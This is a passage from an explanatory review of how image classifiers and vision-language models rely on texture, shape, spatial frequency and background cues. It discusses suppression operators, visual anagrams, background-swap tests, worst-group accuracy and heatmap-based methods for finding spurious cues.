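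A comparison between operators is fair only if they remove similar amounts of useful information. Suppose a network loses 10 points of accuracy for every tenth of the useful information that a texture operator removes, but only 5 points for every tenth that a shape operator removes. An experimenter who removes two-tenths with the texture operator and eight-tenths with the shape operator will see losses of 20 and 40 points and conclude that shape matters more. If each operator had removed four-tenths, the losses would have been 40 points for texture and 20 for shape.

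Jiang and colleagues argue that the measures in the first table can't detect this problem. They shifted a photograph sideways by five pixels, which left the object perfectly recognisable but sharply lowered the two shape scores. They propose the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) instead, which estimates how much harder it is to tell the classes apart after an operator is applied.

To compute it, they first convert each image into a long list of numbers that record the strength of light-dark patterns of different sizes and directions in different parts of the picture. Statistical methods then reduce the list to at most 15 numbers, chosen to separate the 16 classes as well as possible on the unaltered photographs. The altered photographs go through exactly the same conversion. In the resulting space, let **z**ᵢ be the position of image *i*, **μ**ₖ the average position of the *n*ₖ images in class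 *k*, and **μ** the average of all images. Then

*J* = Σₖ *n*ₖ‖**μ**ₖ − **μ**‖² / Σₖ Σᵢ‖**z**ᵢ − **μ**ₖ‖²,

where the inner sum in the denominator covers the images in class *k*. *J* is large when the classes lie far apart and each is compact. The index is

SDI = 1 − *J*(suppressed) / *J*(clean).

If *J* is 4 for the clean photographs and 3 for the blurred ones, the SDI is 0.25. An SDI of 0 means the classes are as separable as before.

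Jiang and colleagues built a set of 800 photographs using Burgert and colleagues' procedure and altered them at many strengths. They used Gaussian blur to suppress texture and grid distortion to disrupt shape. Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours whatever their colour, while grid distortion warps the picture by shifting regularly spaced points. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet, Inception v3 and MobileNetV4) retained less accuracy under blur than under grid distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, at least as measured by these two operators.

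### Where the reversal comes from

Matching the damage can't be the main reason for the reversal, because most of the reversal was there before the matching. In a pilot test at fixed settings, without equalising SDI, four of the five CNNs lost more from blur than from distortion. The exception, EfficientNet, retained 75% under blur and 73% under distortion. The main change between the two studies was in the operators, as the figures for a standard ResNet-50 show.

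| Study | Shape operator | Retained | Texture operator | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgert and colleagues | Patch shuffling, 6 × 6 | 28% | Bilateral filter | 80% |
| Jiang and colleagues, pilot | Grid distortion | 72% | Gaussian blur | 64% |

Replacing shuffling with grid distortion accounts for 44 points of the change, and replacing the bilateral filter with blur accounts for 16. The split is approximate because the two groups may have used different trained copies of the network and different scoring rules. It fits another result from Burgert and colleagues, who repeated their tests on photographs using Gaussian blur to suppress texture and rotating squares in place to suppress shape. The overall pattern stayed much the same, so switching to blur is probably not enough to reverse it.

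Grid distortion damages local shape much less than shuffling does. A bent wheel still has a continuous rim, and a bent face still has eyes, whereas a 6 × 6 shuffle cuts through both. Edge similarity and gradient correlation miss this difference because they count an edge that has moved as lost. In the pilot, grid distortion lowered them to 0.22 and 0.02, which makes it look at least as destructive as shuffling. If CNNs rely mainly on local shape, as Burgert and colleagues claim, they could cope well with grid distortion because it preserves most of that shape.

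SDI should correct for this by measuring how separable the classes remain, but the correction depends on handcrafted features that also record where each pattern occurs in the picture. Grid distortion moves patterns to new places, so SDI may overstate the damage. If so, the "matched" comparison pairs a mild distortion with a severe blur, which would make the CNNs appear to rely on texture more than they do.

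A second problem is that the researchers fitted the feature space to the same 800 photographs they used for the test. The procedure keeps up to 512 numbers per photograph before it looks for the directions that separate the classes. With so many numbers and so few photographs, some of those directions will fit chance patterns in this set. A fresh set of photographs would probably have a lower *J*, and therefore an SDI above 0, even with no cue removed. Part of the SDI of an altered set may likewise reflect poor fit to the feature space. Jiang and colleagues report broadly similar trends with three other measures of class separation, which suggests that the exact formula for *J* matters little. Testing fresh photographs, or using features from a trained network, would be more informative.

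Gaussian blur also affects more than texture. It lowers gradient correlation to 0.57 in Jiang and colleagues' test, compared with 0.86 for the bilateral filter in Burgert and colleagues' test, so some of the accuracy lost to blur is probably due to weaker edges. Grid distortion affects texture less, preserving about 81% of both texture measures.

The most direct test would apply SDI to patch shuffling and bilateral filtering. If CNNs still lost more from shuffling at equal SDI, the difference between the two studies would come from the operators. If the order reversed, Jiang and colleagues would be right that unequal damage misled the earlier study. Both sets of results indicate that CNNs depend heavily on small-scale structure. Shuffling squares of 37 pixels hurts a standard ResNet-50's performance much more than shuffling squares of 75 pixels, and blurring fine detail hurts it too. The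 results don't show how much of that structure is texture and how much is local shape.

Two other findings depend less on the choice of operator. First, removing colour did the least harm to all ten networks that Jiang and colleagues tested. Burgert and colleagues also found small losses for everyday photographs, though not for most of their medical images. Second, Jiang and colleagues found that vision transformers generally retain more of their performance than CNNs. In the pilot, five transformers averaged 84% under both blur and distortion, while the five CNNs averaged 68% under blur and 72% under distortion.

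### Adding noise at one scale

Since shape and texture are hard to separate, some researchers measure scale instead. Any picture is a sum of light-dark waves, and a wave's spatial frequency is the number of its cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies carry the broad layout, and high frequencies carry the fine detail. An octave is a doubling of frequency, such as from 28 to 56 cycles per image. In a picture 224 pixels wide, that band contains waves between 8 and 4 pixels long.

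Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies people and networks need by adding noise at one frequency band at a time. They converted 1,100 ImageNet photographs to grey, reduced their contrast to 20%, and added noise in one of seven octave-wide bands. For each band, they found the threshold, the noise level at which a person or network fell to 50% accuracy on the usual 16 classes. A low threshold means recognition depends on that band. They then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven thresholds and took its width at half height as the range of frequencies in use.

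For 14 people, the curve was one octave wide (a twofold range of frequencies) and centred between about 28 and 56 cycles per image. Across 76 networks, its width ranged from 2.3 octaves (about fivefold) for a vision transformer to almost 6 octaves (more than sixtyfold) for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. The estimate for people is rough, since bands one octave wide can't reveal a much narrower range, but the curve was still clearly wider for every network in the study than for people.

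The Gaussian blur in Jiang and colleagues' pilot has a standard deviation of 2 pixels. By the usual formula, it leaves about 29% of the contrast at 28 cycles per image and about 1% at 56. This weakens most of the band that people depend on to recognise objects, so it is hard to say that the blur removes only texture.

Filtering out a frequency band removes its information, while adding noise to the band leaves the information in place but makes it harder to detect. Noise also adds a pattern that most networks never saw in training, so a network may fail because it needed that band or because it responded to the noise itself. Subramanian and colleagues note that the two methods give different results even in people.

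Networks with a narrower range tended to have a higher shape bias on cue-conflict images. Width alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias, and width, centre and overall sensitivity to noise together accounted for 51%. But adversarial training widens the range and also raises shape bias, so a high shape bias doesn't require a narrow range. The paper also suggested that narrowing the range might make networks more robust. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea by training CNNs on pictures that kept their structure only in chosen bands. Pushing the networks towards the human band did not make them more resistant to adversarial alterations and sometimes made them less so. Biasing them towards low frequencies made them modestly more resistant.

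### Visual anagrams

Shuffling a picture's patches changes their arrangement, but it also makes the picture unfamiliar. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* by making pictures that show a recognisable object both before and after the rearrangement. Sixteen square patches form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Since both pictures contain the same patches, a network can tell the animals apart only by the arrangement.

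The researchers made the pictures with a diffusion model, starting from random noise. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the picture twice. The first estimate uses the picture as it is and targets one animal. The second uses the picture with its patches rearranged and targets the other animal. The procedure undoes the rearrangement in the second estimate, combines the two estimates, and uses the result to remove a little noise from the picture. After many steps, each arrangement looks like its target animal.

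The set has 72 pairs from nine animal classes. A network's Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which it classifies both animals correctly. Random guessing would score about 1.2% (1/9 × 1/9). A network that ignored arrangement would classify both pictures as the same animal and score 0.

| Model | Training | Configural Shape Score | Pairs out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNets, which see at most 9 to 33 pixels at a time | ImageNet labels | 1–6% | 1–4 |
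| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 17% | 12 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Labels | 24% | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61% | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 78% | 56 |

SigLIP is an image-text model similar to CLIP. Its ViT-B/16 version and the label-trained ViT-B/16 have almost the same ImageNet accuracy (75% and 76%), but SigLIP solves more than three times as many anagrams. The transformer architecture is therefore not enough for a high score, and the difference comes from training, although this comparison can't separate the effect of text from that of the much larger image collection that usually comes with it. *When Models See Wholes* (2026), a later conference summary of this research, reports the same pattern across 86 models. Transformers trained without labels or with text scored high, while both CNNs and transformers trained on labels scored low.

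The best models approached the score of people who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds. Their success doesn't seem to come from clues at the seams between patches. BagNets, which are good at small details, reach 41% to 61% on ImageNet but do little better than guessing on anagrams. This rules out clues that fit within 33 pixels, but a network could still recognise a head that happens to span two neighbouring patches. A network that scores high therefore uses arrangement on a larger scale, but not necessarily the whole outline.

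Doshi and colleagues also restricted which patches could exchange information in DINOv2's middle layers. The score dropped sharply when each patch could exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when it could do so only with more distant ones. This supports the view that the network solves anagrams by relating distant parts of the picture.

A low score is harder to interpret because a network must get both pictures right, and networks trained on photographs may do poorly on these computer-made, black-on-grey paintings whatever the arrangement. A network that named each picture correctly 41% of the time, independently, would solve about 17% of pairs, which is ResNet-50's score. Testing each network on single paintings in the same style, made without the anagram constraint, would show how much of the failure is due to style.

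The anagram score is only moderately correlated with shape bias (*r* = 0.64). Training on stylised pictures and adversarial training both raise shape bias substantially but leave the anagram score almost unchanged. This is further evidence that a network can classify by shape when shape and texture conflict without being good at combining an object's parts.

Anagram results also show that a model may be able to use a cue even if suppressing it causes little loss. CLIP retains 96% of its accuracy after a 3 × 3 shuffle disrupts global arrangement, yet image-text models closely related to it are among the top scorers on anagrams. Such models can probably use arrangement when they have to, but don't need it when the patches alone give the answer. People behave similarly, retaining 97% of their accuracy after the same shuffle.

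### What each operator allows one to conclude

A large loss is evidence that the network needs something the operator removed, but the operator may remove more than its name suggests. If the loss is small, the network can perform nearly as well with what remains, which may include a weaker version of the same cue. Claims about reliance should therefore name the operator and its strength.

| Test | What else it changes | What the result can support |
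|---|---|---|
| Patch shuffling, 3 × 3 | Adds seams and separates objects from their surroundings | A large loss suggests that the network needs large parts in their usual places |
| Patch shuffling, 6 × 6 | Adds more seams and also destroys global shape | A large loss suggests that the network needs connected structure larger than about 37 pixels |
| Grid distortion | Slightly weakens texture | A large loss suggests that the network needs accurate contours and proportions; a small loss doesn't rule out reliance on local shape |
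| Bilateral filter | Slightly weakens edges and leaves about half of the measured texture | A large loss suggests that the network needs fine surface detail; a small loss doesn't show that it can do without texture |
| Gaussian blur | Weakens fine edges as well as texture | A large loss suggests that the network needs fine detail, either on surfaces or along edges |
| Conversion to grey | Almost nothing on the four measures of texture and shape | A large loss suggests that the network needs colour |
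| Noise in one frequency band | Adds an unfamiliar pattern | A large loss shows that noise at that scale disrupts recognition |
| Visual anagrams | Replaces photographs with generated paintings | A high score shows that the network can use the arrangement of parts; a low score may also reflect the style |

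## Changing the background and other context

Shuffling and blurring alter the whole picture, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether a model relied on the object or its surroundings. Experimenters separate the two by testing models on the same kinds of object in different surroundings. They can photograph animals in new places, paste objects onto other backgrounds, or sort existing photographs by background.

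### Familiar and new camera locations

Beery and colleagues, who collected the pictures of cows on a beach, used camera traps to measure the problem. Camera traps are fixed cameras in the wild that take pictures when they detect heat or movement. Each camera's background hardly changes between pictures, and no photographer composes the shot. The study used 57,868 images of 15 kinds of animal from 20 locations in the American Southwest.

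The researchers trained an Inception v3 network on pictures taken at ten locations on even-numbered days. They tested it on pictures taken at the same locations on odd-numbered days, then on pictures from nine new locations.

| Input | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Error more than doubled at new locations, whether the network saw full images or crops. Cropping removes most of the background, and it cut the gap between familiar and new locations from 22 points to 11. But it also makes the animal larger in the network's input, so some of the improvement may come from the extra detail. A crop still includes the ground around the animal's legs, and new locations also differ in lighting, viewing angle and type of camera. The background is therefore only one possible reason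 for the higher error at new locations.

The network may also have learned to recognise the locations. Each location has its own mix of species, so a rock or bush seen in training indicates which animals are likely to be there, much as the metal token on an X-ray indicated the hospital. A simple check would be to show the network empty frames from the training locations and see which animals it predicts.

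Training on more pictures from the same locations improves accuracy at new locations only slightly. Networks trained on a quarter, half and all of the cropped pictures from each training location reached 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4% accuracy at new locations. Research on this problem continues. *WildIng* (2026) uses these photographs, together with camera-trap pictures from the African savanna, to test a method for recognising wildlife across regions.

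### Cutting out and pasting

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, controlled the background directly. They took ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test pictures per class. They separated each object from its surroundings with the GrabCut algorithm and removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. To make a clean background, they deleted the rectangle containing the object in another photograph and filled the hole with copies of a strip from the rest of that picture. They did not use a neural network to fill the hole, because one that had learned to associate insects with flowers might paint in an insect.

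They then pasted each object onto a background from its own class and onto one from a random class. The background gap is the accuracy with same-class backgrounds minus the accuracy with random-class ones.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a same-class background | 82.3% | 89.9% |
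| Object on a random background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Background alone | 17.8% | 43.6% |

For the ImageNet network, the gap is 82.3 − 76.3 = 6.0 points. Accuracy is 96.2 − 76.3 = 19.9 points lower with random backgrounds than on the unaltered photographs, but 13.9 of those points are lost even when the new background comes from the right class. That loss comes from rough edges, missing parts and other effects of pasting. Both sets of pasted pictures have these faults, so comparing the two sets largely cancels them out. About one random background in nine comes from the right class by chance, so the gap between backgrounds that always match and backgrounds that never do would be slightly larger, at about 6.0 × 9/8 = 6.8 points.

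Across the networks in the study, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes alone. The researchers tried finer classes and more training pictures, but neither explained much of the difference.

The last row of the table shows accuracy on pictures with no object, where guessing would give 11%. Networks trained only on backgrounds reached roughly 40% to 50%, so backgrounds carry a good deal of information about the class. However, some of this accuracy may come from object size, because the filled-in box can remain visible. A network trained only on objects against black still scored about 23% on these pictures, though it had never seen a useful background.

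For 87.5% of objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network output the background's class. This is a worst case over many backgrounds, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary change of background causes an error. They also estimate that a standard network needs the background for about 35% of pictures, which it got right in full but wrong when the object was on a random background. The true share is probably lower, because cutting and pasting made some objects harder to recognise.

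An alternative to pasting is to leave the object in place and add noise to the background. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), this lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on loggerhead turtles by 74 points, from 97%, and CLIP's by 54 points, from 85%. The paper presents this as an example of a strong background cue, so the losses are not typical. As in the frequency-band tests, the noise itself may also have caused some of the loss.

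### Sorting real photographs by background

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used real photographs in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* because pasted pictures look artificial. They downloaded 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations. They discarded unclear pictures, including those where the animal did not fill most of the frame, and labelled the backgrounds by hand as snow, grass, water and so on. They then ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a hard group. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

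Wang and colleagues describe the easy backgrounds as common and the hard ones as less common. This is plausible for polar bears, which the model recognised 97.6% of the time on snow and 70.9% on grass. But the procedure sorts backgrounds by accuracy and doesn't count how often each one appears in CLIP's training data.

In the table below, the number in a transformer's name is the width of its patches in pixels, and B and L stand for base and large. LAION-400M and DataComp are collections of captioned web images.

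| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (used to choose the groups) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI's data | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
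| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

ImageNet models generally lost less accuracy than CLIP models of the same design. Larger CLIP models lost less than smaller ones, and CLIP models trained on carefully filtered data lost less than those trained on unfiltered data. More training data alone did not reliably help.

The way the groups were chosen exaggerates the first figure in the table. If a model had a true accuracy of 70% on each of five backgrounds and was tested on 150 photographs of each, chance alone would make its score on the best background about 9 points higher than on the worst. Choosing the groups with half of the photographs and measuring the drop on the other half would remove this effect.

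The choice of test pictures also affects the comparison between CLIP and ImageNet models. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier tests, which made CLIP look robust, targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet models. CounterAnimal targets those of a CLIP model, so it favours ImageNet models in the same way. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to misleading visual cues than linear classifiers, but its test pictures included 50 artefacts known from one dataset. A fair comparison needs groups of pictures chosen without using either kind of model.

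Groups of pictures chosen with one model still provide some information about other models. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared how much accuracy models lost in each class on pictures that lacked a misleading cue. The average correlation between two models' losses was 0.69, so one model's losses typically account for about half of the variation in another's.

Real photographs also differ in more than their backgrounds. CounterAnimal's easy photographs of flamingos show them in water, and its hard ones show them against the sky, where they are probably flying. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, suggest that such differences in pose explain some of the failures. They hid one group of similar patches at a time from CLIP to find which parts of the picture supported its answer, then classed an error as background-driven if those parts were mainly outside the animal.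 CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, and the paper reports background-driven error rates of 6.23% and 7.26%. If these are shares of the errors, background-driven errors account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference between the groups, or about 1 point if they are shares of all photographs.

This method probably underestimates the effect of the background, because it would class an error as animal-driven if the answer depended mainly on the animal, even when the background changed that answer. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) supports the criticism with a different test. When the researchers used masks to isolate the animal before classification, two large CLIP models still showed gaps of about 10% and 6%, almost the same as without the masks, so the background can't fully explain the gaps in those models.

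Agarwal and colleagues built their own test, using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 24 points, with almost no loss for some classes and more than 50 points for others. The editing itself may have caused some of this loss, since an image editor can alter the object or add things it associates with the new scene. Testing CLIP on objects edited into new backgrounds of their usual kind would show how much.

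### Accuracy on the worst group

Average accuracy can hide failures on rare combinations of object and background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore group the test pictures by object and background and report the accuracy of the lowest-scoring group, called worst-group accuracy. For their Waterbirds dataset, they pasted birds onto water or land. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures averaged 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. With a much stronger penalty on large weights during training, the average fell only to 95.7%, while worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%.

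*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives all four figures for OpenAI's CLIP:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbird | 90.5% | 99.1% |

On Waterbirds, CLIP's worst-group accuracy is 70.1%. Its average accuracy is 96% when the four groups are weighted by their share of the training set, where nearly three-quarters of the pictures show landbirds on land, and 87% when they are weighted equally.

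Comparing backgrounds within each row separates the effect of the background from the difficulty of the bird. When the background changes from water to land, CLIP's accuracy falls by 18.2 points on waterbirds but rises by 8.6 on landbirds, so land makes CLIP more likely to answer "landbird" whichever bird is present. Pasting artefacts can't easily explain this, because all four groups contain pasted birds. If birds were harder to see on land, accuracy would fall for both types.

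Worst-group accuracy depends on how the researcher defines the groups. "Waterbirds on land" contains many species, and a good score for the group can hide failure on one of them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested a training method called PDE, which had one of the best worst-group scores on the original Waterbirds. Its score fell by about 35% when the researchers changed the mix of species in the smallest group. Waterbirds also contains some wrong labels, which the same paper corrects in a second version of the dataset.

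### Vision-language models and absent objects

Wang and colleagues also tested two early vision-language models on CounterAnimal. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell by 10 points and MiniGPT-4's by 8, which are smaller drops than many CLIP models had. But the two models started from only 40% and 48%, so LLaVA lost a quarter of its initial accuracy, while OpenAI's ViT-L/14 version of CLIP lost 18% of its own.

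Later tests show the same dependence on surroundings. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) edited photographs to add objects that suited the scene to varying degrees. The surroundings helped vision-language models identify objects that fitted the scene but made it harder to identify those that didn't. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition declines steadily as the object and background become less related in meaning.

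*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) built a benchmark from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly because of a misleading cue. It has 1,364 multiple-choice questions covering 124 kinds of cue, not all of them backgrounds. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% correctly. This score shows that other models share GPT-4o's weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often they fail on ordinary pictures, because the questions came from one model's mistakes.

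Vision-language models can also report an object that the scene suggests but does not contain. *SpurLens* (2025), which presents an automatic way to find cues that suggest an object, asked the open model Qwen2-VL to describe photographs in detail. The model named the absent object in 8.8% of photographs where the cue was strong and in 1.4% of those where it was weak. The two sets contained different photographs, so something other than the cue may have contributed to the gap.

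*DO-Bench* (2026) reduces that problem by asking about two objects in the same scene. One is present but unusual there, and the other is typical of the scene but has been edited out. A model that relies too much on context will say that the first is absent and the second is present. The benchmark also includes a close crop of the unusual object. If the model recognises the object in the crop but not in the full picture, the surroundings or the object's smaller size may have caused the error. If it fails on both, it may be unable to recognise the object.

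The rest of an object can mislead a model in the same way. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), a small benchmark, tests vision-language models on pictures of objects without an essential part. Current models consistently report that the missing part is present. They may infer it from the rest of the object or answer from general knowledge about such objects. Asking the same question without a picture would help show which.

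### When context is good evidence

Using context is not always a fault. Xiao and colleagues point out that people use it too, and that a blurred or distorted object may be impossible to identify without it. In many camera-trap pictures, the animal is tiny, badly lit or half hidden by a bush, so the biologists who label them often use other frames from the same sequence as context.

A model should give the background more weight when the object is less clear. Suppose that 95% of the animals photographed on grass in a region are cows and 5% are camels, so the grass gives odds of 19 to 1 for a cow. If an animal's appearance doesn't depend on its background, a model can multiply these odds by the odds from its appearance. A camel might be 1,000 times as likely as a cow to produce a given sharp outline. The combined odds are then 1,000 to 19, or about 53 to 1, for a camel, and the grass hardly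 matters. If the outline is blurred, a camel might be only three times as likely to produce it. The combined odds are then 19 to 3 for a cow, so "cow" is right 86% of the time. In a region where cows and camels are equally common on grass, answering "cow" for the same blurred outline would be right only 25% of the time.

Context therefore does harm if it overrides clear evidence from the object, or if the model is used where the usual links between objects and backgrounds no longer hold. To test for the first problem, an experimenter can vary the clarity of the object and the background together, and include neutral backgrounds. *How Far Is Too Far?* uses plain black, plain white and random noise with about the same balance of coarse and fine detail as a natural photograph. Using several neutral backgrounds shows whether one of them causes problems of its own. The results for a model that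 uses context sensibly might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Object | Matching background | Neutral background | Mismatched background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and sharp | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Small and blurred | 80% | 55% | 35% |

The background hardly affects sharp objects. For blurred objects, a matching background adds 25 points and a mismatched one subtracts 20. If a large, sharp object lost 20 points on a mismatched background, the model would be relying too much on the background. CounterAnimal is closer to this harmful case, because Wang and colleagues discarded photographs in which the animal was small or unclear.

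Suppose that a proportion *q* of the blurred objects a model has to identify in use have matching backgrounds, which raise accuracy by 25 points compared with neutral backgrounds, and the rest have mismatched ones, which lower it by 20. Context then changes overall accuracy by 25*q* − 20(1 − *q*) points, which is a gain if *q* is above 20/45, or about 44%. An experimenter can estimate *q* from a sample of pictures taken where the model will be used, and should estimate it again whenever the model is used somewhere new.

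## Finding cues that nobody thought to test

Swapping backgrounds or blurring out texture tests a cue that someone has already thought of. To find other cues, researchers look for patterns in heatmaps, analyze a network's internal features, or use an image generator to alter pictures until the network's output changes. These methods only suggest cues, so researchers still need to test each one by changing it and recording what happens to the output.

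### Clustering heatmaps

A heatmap colours each pixel by how much it contributed to a model's output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, make heatmaps by taking the model's score for a class and passing it back through the layers to the pixels. If unit *j* has relevance *R*ⱼ, and unit *i* in the layer below supplied *z*ᵢⱼ of its input, then unit *i* receives

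*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₘ *z*ₘⱼ) *R*ⱼ,

where *m* runs over all the units that feed *j*. A unit with relevance 10 that got three-quarters of its input from one unit and a quarter from another passes back 7.5 and 2.5. Each step only divides the relevance up, so the pixel values add up to the original score.

Nobody can study thousands of heatmaps one at a time, so the researchers group them. They shrink each heatmap for a class to 20 × 20 values and link it to the heatmaps most similar to it. They build a matrix *L* = *D* − *W*, where *W*ᵢⱼ is 1 if heatmaps *i* and *j* are linked and 0 otherwise, and the diagonal of *D* holds the number of links each heatmap has. *L* has one eigenvalue of zero for every completely separate group. Real groups overlap a little, so the researchers look for a jump after several small eigenvalues. For example, values of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.4 would suggest four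 groups. A person then looks at pictures from each group.

The researchers tried this on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 labelled photographs. One of their models was a Fisher vector classifier, an older system that summarises small image patches statistically and is not a deep neural network. It was about as good at finding horses as the neural network they compared it with. Its horse heatmaps formed four groups. One centred on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on a copyright tag, with one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag near the bottom edge. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer found a horse, and when they added it to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". Removing the tag barely affected the neural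 network.

The researchers had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, so this result shows only that clustering can recover a known cue. A second result is better evidence that it can find new ones. The neural network needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled the margins by repeating the border pixels. Clustering exposed a group of aeroplane pictures that the network recognised partly by their plain blue margins, which the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing how they filled the margins strongly affected the output.

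Clustering finds tags and margins easily because they appear in nearly the same place each time. It compares heatmaps position by position, so it will probably miss a cue that moves around the picture or lies on the object itself.

### Why a heatmap shows where and not what

Suppose two networks each give a photograph a "cow" score of 6, one entirely from the texture of the coat and the other entirely from its colour. If both networks use the same pixels, those pixels receive a total relevance of 6 in each case, and the two heatmaps can look the same. A third network that gets 2 points each from shape, texture and colour could also produce that heatmap, because each pixel's value adds these contributions together without recording them separately.

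Even a sharper heatmap doesn't show which property of the highlighted pixels a model used. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw heatmaps that closely followed the boats in their pictures, and concluded that the neural network had used the boats' silhouettes. But the pixels along a silhouette also show the colour of the hull and the contrast between paint and water. Telling these cues apart requires editing the image to change one and keep the others, for example with the suppression operators described earlier. The heatmaps that highlighted the copyright tag were easier to interpret because that part of the picture contained nothing else of interest.

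### Taking a class apart

Internal features can separate properties that share the same pixels. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, began with the last layer of features before the output. For class *k*, a network computes the score

*f*ₖ(*x*) = Σⱼ *w*ₖⱼ *φ*ⱼ(*x*) + *b*ₖ,

where *φ*ⱼ(*x*) is the strength of feature *j* in picture *x*, *w*ₖⱼ is its weight for the class, and *b*ₖ is a constant. The researchers calculated the products *w*ₖⱼ *φ*ⱼ(*x*) for every training picture in a class and applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most from picture to picture. The score then becomes a constant plus one contribution from each component. For hummingbirds, one component was high in pictures that contained a bird feeder.

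Their ResNet-50 had 2,048 features, too many to check every component for every class. For each class, the researchers took the 128 components that varied most and, for each one, adjusted the pixels of a plain grey image to increase that component. Generating these images requires a network with adversarial training, because an ordinary one produces meaningless noise. They kept the ten components whose generated images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A person then looked at each generated image, the five training pictures with the highest values, and their heatmaps, and marked the component if all of these pointed to something other than the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and yielded 337 components. A second person rejected 15 of them, leaving 322 in 233 classes. Among them were graffiti for freight cars,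 plants for koalas and jets of water for fireboats.

To check these findings, the researchers sorted the 9 million photographs in the OpenImages collection by component value and looked for ones that showed the cue without the object. Several networks classified bees on a bird feeder as hummingbirds, even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. The researchers then collected 75 photographs of the cue alone for each of 100 cues and compared them with ordinary test pictures of the class. Their score, AUC, is the probability that a random picture of the object gets a higher class probability than a random picture of the cue alone. A network that didn't rely on the cue should score close to 1, and a score of 0.5 would mean that its class probabilities didn't separate the two kinds of picture.

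| Network | Main training images | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 0.917 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Captioned web images | 0.912 |

Cues found in one network therefore also mislead others, including transformers that were not used in the search. The scores overstate how often this happens, though, because the researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four networks had misclassified. The ResNet-50 in the first row was one of the four, which probably lowered its score.

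The method also misses two kinds of cues. Principal component analysis works on differences from the class average, so it can't detect a cue that is equally strong in every training picture. The people labelling the components also marked only those that pointed away from the object, so if a network recognised cheetahs entirely by their fur, they would not have marked that cue.

### Sparse autoencoders

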